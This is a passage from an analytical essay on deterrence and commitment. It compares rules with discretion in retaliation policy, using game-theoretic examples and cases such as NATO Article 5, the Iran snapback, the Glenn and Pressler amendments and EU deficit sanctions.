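Obama prepared to strike Syria. On 29 August the British House of Commons voted 285 to 272 against taking part. Two days later Obama announced that he had decided on military action but would first ask Congress to approve it. Approval looked unlikely. Before Congress could vote, Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons, and Syria agreed. By June 2014 international inspectors had overseen the removal of the roughly 1,300 tons Syria had declared.

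Obama's critics, including his former defense secretary Leon Panetta, thought the failure to strike had damaged American credibility. Obama later said he was proud of the decision, and his defenders note that air strikes could not have removed as much of the stockpile as the agreement did. The critics' case became stronger in April 2017, when a sarin attack killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun. A joint investigation by the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons held the Syrian government responsible, so the agreement had not ended the use of sarin.

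The red line's effect is hard to judge. It had failed to prevent the attack on Ghouta, but Syria gave up its declared weapons while a strike still seemed possible. The risk of losing public support by not acting clearly did not compel Obama to strike. Polls showed that more Americans opposed a strike than supported one, so carrying out the threat might have lost him more support than dropping it. This fits Snyder and Borghard's claim that the public judges leaders more on the policy than on their consistency.

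### Binding the signal instead of the response

If pledges are often too weak to bind a government, Sawada and colleagues propose an easier commitment, in which the government binds itself to reveal how determined it is but stays free to fight or back down. In their model, a defender holds something that a challenger wants. The defender is either resolved, meaning it would rather fight than give the thing up, or unresolved, and only the defender knows which. The challenger sees what the defender does, then decides whether to attack.

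A resolved defender can prove its resolve by *burning money*, which means spending money it cannot recover, for example on a troop deployment. It has to spend enough that an unresolved defender would not find it worthwhile to do the same. Alternatively, it can make a pledge, which carries a penalty only if the challenger attacks and the defender backs down.

Sawada and colleagues also consider a defender that chooses its spending rule before it knows how resolved it will be. A law might require a certain deployment if the government turns out to be resolved and forbid it otherwise. An unresolved government then cannot imitate a resolved one, so the deployment can be as cheap as possible provided it is visible.

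The table is a new calculation using values that Sawada and colleagues use for one of their graphs. For a resolved defender, the prize is worth 3 and fighting is worth 0.3 on average. For an unresolved defender, the prize is worth 0.8 and fighting is worth −1.02 on average. Giving up the prize is worth 0. One challenger in three wants the prize enough to attack even a defender that is certain to fight. The chance that the defender is resolved is set here at 30%.

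| Method | Spent by a resolved defender | Defender's average payoff | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending chosen after learning its resolve | 0.53 | 0.47 | 10% |
| Spending rule fixed in advance | 0.10 | 0.60 | 10% |
| Pledge that costs 0.6 to break | 0 | 0.44 | 17% |
| Pledge that costs more than 1.02 to break | 0 | 0.77 | 33% |

The strongest pledge is best for the defender because it makes even an unresolved defender prefer fighting to breaking the pledge. That deters every challenger who can be deterred, but the rest meet a defender who always fights, so war is more than three times as likely as under a spending rule. The weaker pledge also leads to more war, because unresolved defenders sometimes bluff. Challengers know this, and some of them challenge a defender who is in fact willing to fight. A spending rule avoids both problems, and Sawada and colleagues prove that it gives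 the defender a higher payoff than any pledge too weak to prevent bluffing, if a cheap enough signal is available.

When the defender is more likely than not to be resolved, the best rule reverses the signal by having the unresolved defender spend, so doing nothing indicates resolve. If the chance of resolve is 80%, this lowers average spending because the defender spends 0.1 only one time in five instead of four times in five.

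Sawada and colleagues suggest enforcing such a rule through laws and automated systems, and see a precedent in the American DEFCON system of alert levels. During the Cuban missile crisis, McNamara told the president's advisers that the Soviet Union would notice at once if American forces reduced their alert. He also wanted the bombers to stand down soon because the alert was using up many spare parts. The alert was visible and costly, but officials could still choose its level. A binding rule would have to remove that choice, and someone would have to establish how resolved the government really was. In the example, an unresolved government would gain 0.43 by spending 0.1 and passing itself off as resolved, so it has a strong reason to misreport. Sawada and colleagues assume that the rule always holds and leave imperfect commitment to future work.

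They also assume a single known challenger whose attack is obvious. If the culprit were uncertain, a rule about signals would have one advantage, which is that a false alarm would not oblige the defender to strike anyone. But the rule would not make the defender punish on weaker evidence than it otherwise would. A government that had proved its resolve beyond doubt could still decide to wait at a posterior of 57%, and an attacker who was good at hiding could count on that.

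## What discretion is worth

The first argument for discretion is that a government that is only 57% sure who attacked it may find out if it waits before retaliating, though waiting gives up some deterrence.

### Evidence that arrives later

Suppose the posterior probability of guilt is 1/2, and the defender gains 1/2 from a correct punishment and loses 1/2 from a wrongful one. Punishing now is worth 0 on average, because the possible gain and loss cancel. If the defender waits until it knows the truth, it punishes only when the suspect is guilty. It then gains 1/2 half the time, so waiting is worth 1/4 on average.

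Waiting is worth much less when the defender is already fairly sure. At a posterior of 90%, punishing now is worth 0.4 and punishing after the truth comes out is worth 0.45. If the investigation can be wrong, waiting may be worth nothing. If investigators are right four times in five, waiting is still worth 0.15 at a posterior of 50%. At 90%, it is worth nothing, because a report that clears the suspect lowers the posterior only to 69% and the defender would punish anyway.

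But a defender doesn't need discretion to wait, because a rule can include an investigation. Under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, an armed attack on one NATO member counts as an attack on all. According to NATO's *Collective defence and Article 5* (2025), the allies agreed on 12 September 2001 that Article 5 would cover the previous day's attacks on the United States if they proved to have been directed from abroad. On 2 October, after a briefing on the investigations, the allies confirmed that Article 5 applied.

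The earlier example with one attacker shows how much an investigation can help. The attacker's gain is 1/3, and the alarm sounds after three-quarters of attacks and in a quarter of the other rounds. Suppose the defender punishes only after alarms confirmed by investigators, who are right four times in five. Confirmed alarms then follow 60% of attacks and occur in 5% of rounds without one. A rule under which the defender punishes after slightly more than 60% of confirmed alarms stops every attack, and in 1,200 rounds it leads to about 36 wrongful punishments, compared with 200 without the investigation. Under discretion, attacks also fall, from one round in four to one in thirteen.

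Late retaliation can't disrupt an attack that has already ended, and a punishment next year may worry an attacker less than one next week. If the attacker gave delayed punishment half as much weight, even punishing every confirmed alarm would not deter it in this example.

A rule also has to set a deadline for the investigation before anyone knows how hard the case will be. A two-week deadline in Solar Sunrise would have forced the United States to decide before investigators reached California. An attacker who knows the deadline only has to keep a false trail convincing until then. Officials with discretion can keep investigating while the evidence is improving, but they can also use the investigation as an excuse never to decide.

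### Cases nobody foresaw

A government writing a rule has to imagine attacks that haven't happened yet. Lawmakers have the same difficulty, and Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, analyzed two ways of dealing with it. They can pass a *rule*, which settles what the law requires before people act, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. Or they can pass a *standard*, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, and let a court decide afterwards what counts as excessive.

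Writing a precise rule takes more work than writing a standard, because lawmakers have to study many situations in advance, including some that will never arise. Applying a standard takes more work in each case, because people have to guess what a court will decide and the court has to work out the answer. A precise rule therefore usually takes less work overall when the conduct is common and similar from case to case, while a standard takes less when the conduct is rare and varied. If a rule takes 100 more units of work to write and saves 4 units per case, the savings equal the extra work after 25 cases.

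This seems to favor standards for retaliation. NATO has acted under Article 5 only once since the treaty was signed in 1949. Even a long list of armed attacks written that year would probably have left out terrorists with hijacked airliners. The treaty says only "armed attack", so the allies could apply it to al-Qaeda's attacks in 2001.

Precise rules can also be *overinclusive*, covering harmless conduct, or *underinclusive*, missing harmful conduct. A rule to strike Iraq whenever an intrusion came through the Emirates would have been both. But Kaplow distinguishes how detailed a law is from when its content is settled. Lawmakers can write a rule with many exceptions, and a court can apply a standard crudely. So some of the mistakes that critics blame on rules come from keeping the rules simple.

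The cost argument is also weaker than it looks, because retaliation is rarer than the decisions it is meant to influence. A government may consider an attack many times for each one it carries out, and it has to predict the response each time. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to act in line with a rule when they can easily find out what it requires than with a standard whose content is decided only after they have acted.

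A standard can still make the response mandatory. A judge who finds that someone drove at an excessive speed can't normally waive the fine just because the drive is over. A government could bind itself to punish any "major" attack on its hospitals and let independent experts decide afterwards which attacks were major. It could then respond to new kinds of attack, but couldn't overlook one whenever punishment looked inconvenient. Attackers would still have to guess which attacks the experts would consider major.

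### Conduct just below a published line

If the trigger is precise, attackers also know how much they can do without setting it off. In an invented example, an attacker can do any amount of harm up to 80 and gains as much as the defender loses. The defender always identifies the attacker and punishes any attack that reaches a threshold. It can announce a threshold of 50 or keep the threshold secret, in which case the attacker thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere between 30 and 70.

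| Attacker's loss if punished | Harm done with an announced line | Harm done with a secret line |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Just under 50 | 30 |
| 40 | Just under 50 | 80 |

When the punishment is severe, keeping the line secret makes the attacker stay out of the whole doubtful range. When it is milder, secrecy makes the attacker strike at full strength, because it keeps 40 even after the punishment and would get only 30 by playing safe. If the line had been announced, the attacker would have held back, since restraint would have brought it almost 50.

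A secret line also gives the attacker a reason to test it. Suppose the attacker loses 100 when punished. An attack of 40 has a one in four chance of crossing the line, so it gains 15 on average, compared with 30 from an attack known to be safe. But if nothing happens, the attacker has learned that 40 is safe and can gain an extra 10 from every later attack. On average, this makes up for the initial loss after two more attacks, provided the line stays where it is. The defender could keep moving the line, but it would then sometimes punish attacks it had ignored a month before, which its allies might find hard to support.

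The defender can publish a rule without offering such a safe zone if the punishment increases with the harm. If the attacker receives slightly more than one unit of punishment for each unit of harm, every attack leaves it worse off, even if it knows the exact formula. The defender can also add up small attacks over a year and respond to the total. Either way, the defender has to find out who was behind many small attacks and be willing to answer attacks that hardly seem worth a confrontation.

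### Deterrence by doubt

Sometimes ambiguity deters by itself. According to *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008), Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s but not in the late 1990s. He rejected a suggestion to prove they were gone because he thought the truth would encourage his enemies to attack.

Baliga and Sjöström model a strong country that may attack a weak one. The weak country can secretly try to build weapons. The strong country is one of three types. A hawk wants to attack in any case, a dove would rather not, and an opportunist wants to attack only if the weak country is unarmed. Inspectors never make mistakes, but the weak country can refuse to let them in.

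In an invented example based on the model, the strong country has a 10% chance of being a hawk, a 40% chance of being an opportunist and a 50% chance of being a dove. If attacked, the weak country loses 100 if it is unarmed and 60 if it is armed. Weapons cost 10, and the program always succeeds. If everyone can see the arsenal, both hawks and opportunists attack an unarmed country, so it loses 50 on average. Only hawks attack an armed country, so it loses 6 on average. The weak country builds weapons because they reduce its average loss by 44, which is more than they cost.

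If nobody can see the arsenal, having weapons no longer changes the chance of an attack and only reduces the damage from one. Some opportunists hold back because the country might be armed. If this lowers the chance of an attack to 25%, weapons that reduce the damage by 40 save 10 on average, which equals their cost. The weak country is then indifferent between arming and not arming, and in equilibrium it arms often enough to keep opportunists unsure, but not always.

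The strong country benefits because it faces an armed opponent less often. If it could see that the weak country was unarmed, it could not commit to leaving that country alone. Baliga and Sjöström point out that the strong country in effect makes this commitment by forgoing inspections.

The result depends on the price of weapons. In the example, if they cost less than 4, the weak country would always build them, because the threat from hawks alone would justify the cost. If they were very expensive, it would not build them even under inspection, so there would be no buildup for ambiguity to prevent. An armed country also needs a reason not to reveal its weapons. In the model, its leader might be someone who would share them with terrorists. If the country revealed an arsenal, the strong country would suspect this and be more likely to attack.

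Doubt also leads some opportunists to attack a country they would have left alone if they had known it was armed. In the example, the weak country is attacked 25% of the time under ambiguity but only 10% of the time if it arms openly. Its average loss, including the cost of any weapons, is 25 under ambiguity and 16 if it arms openly. Baliga and Sjöström confirm that ambiguity can help the strong country and harm the weak one. They also find that tough demands for inspections always increase the risk of proliferation, since a country that expects to reveal its arsenal has more reason to build one.

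A country may also have one adversary that would attack if the country were weak and another that would strike first if it were becoming strong. In *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, whether the country can keep both in doubt about its strength depends on how hawkish they are and how accurate their intelligence is.

These models deal with uncertainty about a country's weapons, so they don't show that a vague policy on retaliation deters. But a government can hide how resolute it is in a similar way. Suppose an attacker would gain 40 from an attack and lose 100 if punished. It then holds back if it expects punishment at least 40% of the time. Resolute governments punish 80% of attacks and irresolute ones 20%. If the attacker can't tell them apart and thinks both equally common, it expects punishment 50% of the time and attacks none of them. If only one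 government in four is resolute, it expects punishment 35% of the time and attacks them all. Vagueness can therefore protect an irresolute government, but a resolute one may do better to make its intentions clear.

### NATO and cyberattacks

NATO leaves attackers unsure which cyberattacks would count as armed attacks and how it would respond. At their Brussels summit in 2021, the allies reaffirmed that the North Atlantic Council, their main political body, would decide "on a case-by-case basis" when a cyberattack would lead them to invoke Article 5. They added that the combined impact of several significant attacks might amount to an armed attack. Digital Watch's *Cyberattacks now can invoke Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty* quotes both statements.

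NATO still took this position in its November 2025 explanation of Article 5. The treaty sets out no specific procedure for triggering the obligation. The victim has to request or accept help, and each ally then takes "such action as it deems necessary", with or without armed force. During the drafting, the Europeans wanted the United States to send its forces automatically if one of them came under attack, but the United States refused to make such a specific pledge.

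NATO leaders reaffirmed their general commitment to Article 5 at their July 2026 summit in Ankara, calling it "ironclad", according to Interfax-Ukraine's *NATO allies reaffirm commitment to Article 5 of Washington Treaty*. NATO's *Statement of condemnation by the North Atlantic Council* (2026) describes Russia's "persistent malicious cyber activities" as a threat to allied security. The allies were prepared to respond "at a time and in a manner of our choosing", according to the text quoted in Bir's *NATO condemns Russia’s 'malicious' cyber activities* (2026).

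With this wording, the allies avoid telling Russia how much damage it can do without a collective response. The 2021 statement on combined attacks also makes it riskier for Russia to rely on a series of small attacks. But the allies may disagree about the evidence when they most need to respond. Mark Warner, who then chaired the US Senate Intelligence Committee, imagined a Russian cyberattack on Ukraine that spread to Poland, cut off power to hospitals and caused road accidents involving American troops. In The Express Tribune's *Cyberattack on NATO could trigger collective defence clause*, he said the allies had not agreed on "what level of attribution is needed". He thought strategic ambiguity might still be the right choice, but questioned whether the Russians understood the red lines.

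In the opinion piece *Is NATO's Article 5 sufficient in the age of hybrid threats*, Meer considers the flexibility of Article 5 a strength, but one that adversaries try to exploit through hybrid threats. CEPA, a think tank, counts sabotage, election interference and cyberattacks among Russia's hybrid attacks on democracies. Since these attacks have continued, NATO's ambiguity has not prevented all of them. The ambiguity may have helped prevent much more damaging attacks, but so may the fear of war with the United States.

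### An exit at a price

Monetary economists have looked for ways to combine commitment with some flexibility. A central bank that has promised low inflation is tempted to break its promise, because unexpected inflation can stimulate the economy for a while. A strict rule removes the temptation but also stops the bank from helping in an emergency.

In 1992 the economist Susanne Lohmann proposed an *escape clause*. The government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but it can dismiss the banker if it accepts some harm to itself. In ordinary times, that harm outweighs the benefit of dismissal. After an extreme shock, the benefit would be greater, so the banker avoids dismissal by accepting more inflation, which helps the government in the emergency.

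A defender could write its rule so that it may skip a punishment by accepting a fixed penalty. In the example with one attacker, the defender loses 1/2 when it punishes wrongly. If the penalty were smaller than that, the defender would skip punishment after every alarm once attacks had stopped, and the attacker would start attacking again. If the penalty were 1, the defender would punish after ordinary false alarms but could still skip a punishment likely to start a war in which it would lose 10.

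The exit therefore protects the defender from unusually dangerous punishments, but it can't spare innocent parties in ordinary cases without weakening the rule. A central bank needs its escape clause only after rare shocks that everyone can see, such as a deep recession. But if a retaliation rule has deterred all attacks, every alarm is false, so the defender always has the same excuse not to retaliate, and its evidence may be secret. Lohmann, in *Why Do Institutions Matter*, later used audience costs to explain how institutions can make commitments that are both credible and flexible. For a retaliation rule, this would work only if the audience could tell a real emergency from an excuse.

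In one respect, an exit is safer for a defender than for a government that has fixed its exchange rate. When investors expect a devaluation, defending the currency becomes more expensive, which may bring the devaluation about. Attackers who expect a defender to use its exit attack more often, but this makes the defender's alarms more convincing and so gives it less reason to use the exit.

### A cap on inflation and a minimum response

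Another approach limits discretion without penalizing departures from the rule. Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, asked how much freedom a central bank should have when it has private information about the economy. The public wants the bank to act on this information but can't check whether the bank is using it as an excuse for inflation.

Athey and colleagues found that society can achieve the best available result by legislating a cap on inflation and letting the central bank choose any rate below it. The cap should be tighter when the bank is more tempted to create surprise inflation, and if the temptation is strong enough, the bank should have no discretion.

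A defender with secret intelligence has a similar problem, but it is tempted to do too little, so it needs a minimum response instead of a cap. A government could commit to minimum sanctions whenever specified evidence emerged and remain free to do more. If it also worried about overreacting in anger, it could set a maximum for cases where the evidence is weak.

A minimum response matters only when the government wants to do less, and sometimes it will want to do less because it has secret proof that the suspect is innocent. The inflation cap doesn't have this drawback. If an honest government had such proof for half of all false alarms, it could use an exception to halve its wrongful punishments. But if nobody else could check the proof, a less honest government would claim the exception every time. The government therefore has to either punish some parties it knows to be innocent or show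 its evidence to someone potential attackers trust.

A state that commits to a minimum punishment also has to show that it met the minimum. Anyone can check on a central bank by looking up the inflation rate, but other potential attackers might never hear of a covert cyber operation, even a severe one. Sanctions are easier to see and to adjust in size.

Article 5 already works somewhat like a very low minimum response, since each ally must help but can choose how. In October 2001 the allies agreed on eight measures, including more intelligence sharing, blanket overflight clearances and access to ports and airfields. At the United States' request, they also sent seven radar aircraft to help patrol American skies.

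## What automatic triggers have done in treaties and laws

Article 5 leaves each ally to decide what help to give. Some other treaties and laws fix the response to a violation in advance, but someone still has to make an official *finding* that the trigger has occurred. A government that would rather not respond can refuse to make the finding, delay it or read the trigger narrowly. If governments often do this, then making a response automatic moves discretion from the response to the finding.

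Some violations are public, such as a nuclear test that the testing country announces. For others, officials have to infer from intelligence what happened and who did it. Only cases of this second kind bear directly on the choice facing a defender that is unsure who attacked it. The public cases are still useful, because doubt about the facts can't explain what officials did in them.

### Nuclear tests in 1998

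The Glenn Amendment, an American law that Congress rewrote in 1994, came close to a fully automatic trigger. If the president determined that a country outside the five recognized nuclear powers had detonated a nuclear device, the United States had to end most aid and all arms sales to it, refuse it government credit, stop American banks from lending to its government and oppose World Bank loans to it. The president could delay the sanctions briefly but could not waive them.

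India carried out nuclear tests on 11 and 13 May 1998 and announced them. President Clinton made the finding on 13 May. Pakistan tested on 28 and 30 May, and he made the finding on the 30th. Seismologists doubted some of the yields the two governments claimed, but nobody doubted that both had exploded nuclear devices.

Since the finding allowed no leniency, the pressure shifted to easing the penalties. American farmers stood to lose wheat sales to Pakistan, which bought the wheat with US government credit guarantees, and by mid-July Congress had exempted agricultural credit. In October it let the president waive many of the other sanctions for a year, and in 1999 it gave him permanent waiver power. President George W. Bush lifted the remaining nuclear sanctions on both countries on 22 September 2001, when he wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

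The sanctions were nearly certain to follow a test and very unlikely to hit a country that hadn't tested, so in the condition *g* ≤ *L* × (*a* − *f*), *a* was close to 1 and *f* close to 0. The sanctions still didn't deter Pakistan, which had just watched the United States punish India. Pakistan's leaders badly wanted to answer India's tests, and their country had already lost most of its American aid under an earlier law. The threat was believable because the finding was reliable, but *L* was still too small.

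### Excessive deficits in the European Union

The EU treaties cap government deficits at 3% of GDP. A country that exceeds the cap faces a series of recommendations and warnings and, if it uses the euro, possible fines. In 2003 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed each step, and the Council of member countries' ministers had to approve it by a qualified majority, in which larger countries had more votes.

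In 2003 the Council found that both Germany and France had excessive deficits. In the autumn the Commission concluded that neither had done enough to reduce them and asked the Council to move both to the last stage before sanctions. The figures came from the two governments, so the facts weren't in dispute, but the ministers disagreed about how much a government should cut in a weak economy. On 25 November the proposals failed to win the required majority. Neither country could vote on the proposals against it, but each could vote on the other's case. The Council then adopted conclusions that put both procedures on hold.

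The Commission took the Council to court. In July 2004 the Court of Justice annulled the Council's conclusions because the Council had departed from the steps in the treaty, but it held that the failed vote was not a decision it could annul. The ministers therefore could not formally suspend the procedure, but they could achieve much the same result by not reaching a majority.

In 2011, during the euro crisis, the EU changed how the Council votes on fines. A fine recommended by the Commission now takes effect unless a qualified majority of the Council rejects it within ten days. Under this rule, called *reverse qualified majority voting*, a group of ministers large enough to block a proposal in 2003 might be too small to stop a fine.

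The change gave the Commission's judgment more weight. In July 2016 the Council found that Spain and Portugal had not taken effective action on their deficits. The Commission could have recommended fines of up to 0.2% of GDP, which the Council would have struggled to block. It recommended fines of zero, and the Council agreed. When a journalist asked Commission president Jean-Claude Juncker that year why the Commission had given France extra room in its budget, he answered "because it is France". In the procedure's first 25 years, no country paid a fine for an excessive deficit.

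The procedure could also miss a violation because it relied on the governments' own accounts. In 2004 Greece revised its deficit for the previous year from 1.7% of GDP to 4.6%.

### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

Negotiators used a similar reversal in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in exchange for sanctions relief. In Resolution 2231, the UN Security Council ended six earlier resolutions on Iran but included a way to restore them, known as the *snapback*.

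*Will the Iran Plan of Action "snapback" provision have a wider impact* (Sievers and Daws, 2015) reproduces the relevant paragraphs. Any country in the agreement could notify the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance". The Council then had to vote within 30 days on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If the Council didn't adopt one, the old resolutions applied again after the thirtieth day.

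Under the usual procedure, Russia or China could have vetoed a proposal to restore the sanctions. The snapback instead put the continuation of relief to a vote, so a single permanent member could bring the sanctions back by vetoing it. John Bolton, a former US ambassador to the UN, feared that others could later use the same device to get around an American veto. Sievers and Daws answer that any permanent member could have vetoed Resolution 2231 and could veto any future resolution containing a snapback.

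The resolution let a single participant make the finding based on its own belief, so it mattered who counted as a participant. The United States left the agreement in 2018 but tried to use the snapback in August 2020. In a letter that the UN Security Council (2020) circulated, the United States claimed a "fixed right" to do so because Resolution 2231 named it as a participant. Nearly all the other Council members rejected the claim, and most governments acted as if the sanctions had not returned.

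France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which had stayed in the agreement, used the snapback on 28 August 2025. *Lettre datée du 28 août 2025, adressée au Secrétaire général* (Beutin, Dharmadhikari and Woodward, 2025) forwarded their foreign ministers' notification, which cites reports by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. By May 2025, Iran had 408.6 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, although the agreement allowed it at most 300 kg, enriched to no more than 3.67%. Iran had also stopped the inspections the agreement required.

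The IAEA had been reporting such breaches since July 2019, so the evidence alone doesn't explain why the three governments waited six years. They had started the agreement's dispute process in January 2020 and spent much of the following years negotiating. Even in August 2025 they offered to extend Resolution 2231 if Iran cooperated with inspectors, addressed concerns about its uranium and returned to serious talks. But their power to restore the sanctions was due to expire with the resolution on 18 October, so they could no longer hold it back as a threat.

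On 19 September four members of the Security Council voted to continue sanctions relief for Iran, nine voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The resolution needed nine votes in favor, so it would have failed even if no member had a veto. A week later the Council voted down a Chinese and Russian proposal to extend the relief for six months, according to UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2025). The sanctions returned at 20:00 New York time on 27 September, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint statement by the Foreign Ministers of France, Germany and the UK* (2025).

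Iran told the Council that it had not breached the agreement, although it had announced beforehand that it would stop carrying out its commitments. Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs presents stopping as a remedy for the other side's failures, and says that Iran had itself started the dispute process in May 2018, after the American withdrawal. The three European governments, in a letter on the UK government website, say that Iran "publicly departed" from its commitments. The two sides therefore agreed on much of what Iran had done, but not on whether it was entitled to do it.

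They also disagreed about whether France, Germany and the United Kingdom could make the finding. The British representative told the Council that a participant only had to give notice of what it believed. In *Letter dated 18 October 2025*, Fu, Iravani and Polyanskiy (2025) replied on behalf of China, Iran and Russia that the three European governments had no right to use the snapback because they had broken their own commitments and hadn't exhausted the dispute process. On this view, Resolution 2231 expired in full on 18 October and the sanctions never came back.

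### Sanctions without a committee

A year later, governments still disagreed about whether the sanctions were in force. The snapback should have revived the old resolutions, along with a committee to oversee the sanctions and a panel of experts to report on violations. The committee works by consensus. In April 2026 China and Russia apparently opposed an American request to update the sanctions list and rejected the candidates for the panel, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The committee also had no chair. *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (Massoud, 2026) reports that this dispute had delayed the choice of leaders for the Council's other committees.

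On 17 September 2026 China and Russia vetoed a resolution to extend the panel's mandate for a year. Eleven members voted for it, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). In *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts’ mandate*, the British ambassador, MacIntosh, insists that the sanctions bind every UN member but accepts that the panel will no longer operate. The United States now wants to set up an independent panel with other countries, according to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). The United States also accuses Russia of sending Iran fighter aircraft and armored vehicles in late 2025.

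The drafters had reversed the veto only for the vote that restored the sanctions. Russia and China could still block the further decisions needed to enforce them. So discretion over the response had moved partly to the three governments that made the finding and partly to those that had to carry out the sanctions.

The snapback's effect on Iran's behavior is harder to judge. The threat didn't keep Iran within the limits after 2019, but by then Iran had already lost the relief from American sanctions that was a large part of its reward for complying. The 12-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025 and the American and Israeli attack on Iran in February 2026 make it nearly impossible to isolate the effect of the restored sanctions.

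### Certifying that Pakistan had no bomb

American officials had much less public evidence when they applied the Pressler Amendment of 1985. The law allowed Pakistan to receive American aid and military equipment only if the president certified each year that Pakistan had no nuclear explosive device and that the aid would significantly reduce the risk of its acquiring one. As with the snapback, the punishment, in this case a cutoff of aid and equipment, took effect if nobody acted.

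Pakistan denied that it was building a bomb, but American intelligence agencies had growing evidence that it was. President Reagan, and then President George H. W. Bush in 1989, still certified that Pakistan did not possess one. Pakistan was the main route for American weapons to the rebels fighting Soviet troops in Afghanistan, so ending the aid could have damaged a policy that both presidents valued more. The wording also made certification easier, because a country that keeps the parts of a bomb separate arguably doesn't possess a bomb. In November 1988 Reagan warned Congress that it might become difficult or impossible to judge this with certainty.

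In October 1990 Bush didn't certify that Pakistan had no bomb, and the aid stopped. The United States also withheld F-16 fighters that Pakistan had ordered and partly paid for. By then the evidence of a bomb was stronger, and Pakistan's help mattered less because the last Soviet troops had left Afghanistan in February 1989. In Baliga and colleagues' terms, both *v*, the value of a correct punishment, and the posterior *β* had risen. Even without the Pressler Amendment, a president might have cut off the aid at about the same time.

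The law may still have had some influence. Pakistan had a reason not to assemble a complete weapon as long as doing so would end the aid, and it did not test one until 1998. But once the United States had stopped the aid, it had little left to withhold.

### The Salisbury poisoning

Under a 1991 American law on chemical and biological weapons, the president has 60 days to decide whether a country has used such weapons once the executive branch has persuasive information pointing to a "substantial possibility" that it did. If he finds that it did, the law requires sanctions on aid, arms sales, government credit and sensitive exports. Three months later, he must impose at least three more sanctions from a list of six unless he certifies that the country has stopped using the weapons, has given reliable assurances for the future and will allow inspections. He can waive sanctions on national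 security grounds.

On 4 March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a nerve agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter. Eight days later Prime Minister Theresa May told Parliament that Russia was "highly likely" to be responsible. Russia denied it. In April the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons confirmed which poison the attackers had used but did not say who they were.

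The United States accused Russia publicly within two weeks and expelled 60 Russian officials on 26 March. It didn't make the finding under the 1991 law until 6 August, five months after the attack. The second round of sanctions was due in November, and the administration told Congress that Russia had not met the conditions for avoiding them. But it only imposed the sanctions in August 2019. They covered international loans, some American bank lending to the Russian government and certain exports, and left out the harsher options of downgrading diplomatic relations and restricting flights by Russian state airlines.

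Doubt about the culprit can't explain the delay, because the United States had already punished Russia by expelling the officials. That response was optional, and it came more than four months before the finding that triggered the mandatory one. The 1991 law set deadlines, but if the executive branch missed them, nobody else had the power to make the finding.

### Why some findings came faster than others

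| Violation | Was it public? | Who had to make the finding | Delay before the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests | Yes | US president | Two days |
| French and German failure to cut deficits | Largely | EU ministers | They never made it |
| Iranian breaches of the nuclear limits | Largely | Any participant in the agreement | Six years |
| Pakistani possession of a bomb | No | US president | Probably years |
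| Nerve agent attack in Salisbury | No | US president or his officials | Five months |

The delays depended more on how much interpretation the trigger required than on whether the act was public. Identifying an announced nuclear explosion takes no judgment. Iran's enrichment was almost as visible, but three governments had to decide whether it amounted to "significant non-performance" and whether to say so yet. France and Germany published their deficits, and the argument was about whether they were doing enough to reduce them. In the two cases based on intelligence, officials used some of the same methods of delay as in the public ones.

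No later evidence has cleared any country that these laws punished, possibly because officials were slow to make findings. The cases therefore provide much more evidence about late punishment than about wrongful punishment. They also leave out countries that gave up a nuclear test or a chemical attack because they expected sanctions, so the laws may have deterred more than these cases show.

### Voting on the finding

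A coalition can have its members vote on the finding, as the EU and the Security Council do. Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, studies how many members should have to agree before a coalition retaliates. He treats the voting rule as a *classifier*, a procedure that sorts cases into attacks and non-attacks and sometimes gets them wrong.

In his model, an adversary gains *B* from an attack if the coalition doesn't retaliate and loses *C* if it does. If *R* is the chance of retaliation, an attack brings the adversary (1 − *R*) × *B* − *R* × *C* on average. The attack is therefore not worthwhile if

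*R* ≥ *B* / (*B* + *C*).

Suppose a coalition has four members. Each votes to retaliate with probability 0.8 after an attack and 0.1 when there was none, and their errors are independent. The table is a new calculation from Aambø's formulas.

| Votes needed | Retaliation after an attack | Retaliation without an attack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99.8% | 34% | 65 points |
| Two | 97% | 5% | 92 points |
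| Three | 82% | 0.4% | 82 points |
| Four | 41% | 0.01% | 41 points |

If the adversary would gain 300 and stands to lose 100, the coalition has to retaliate at least 75% of the time. It can require two or three votes but not unanimity. With unanimity, the adversary attacks whenever its gain is more than about 70% of its possible loss.

The chance of retaliating without an attack doesn't appear in Aambø's condition, because an adversary that holds back in his model neither gains nor loses anything. But he accounts for it when he chooses a threshold, by looking for the largest difference between the two probabilities, which corresponds to *a* − *f* in the earlier condition for deterrence.

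Aambø compares seven ways of weighting the votes of four members, using 14 sets of invented probabilities. Equal votes do best on average, and giving slightly more weight to members with better technology or intelligence does almost as well. Letting one member decide alone does worst. With equal votes, the best threshold is usually two out of four. Aambø calls this majority rule, although he defines a majority as more than half, which would be three.

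He then leaves out one set of probabilities in which the members are almost guessing. In the other 13 sets, a coalition that requires two votes retaliates after about 92% of attacks and in about 12% of cases without an attack. An adversary would attack only if its gain were at least about 11.5 times its loss. Aambø has nuclear coalitions in mind, for which a 12% chance of retaliating by mistake would be intolerable. Two votes score best on his measure because it counts a percentage point of either error as equally bad. A coalition that fears wrongful retaliation more should require three. In the four-member example, this makes mistaken retaliation about 14 times rarer and still deters an adversary whose gain is up to 4.5 times its loss.

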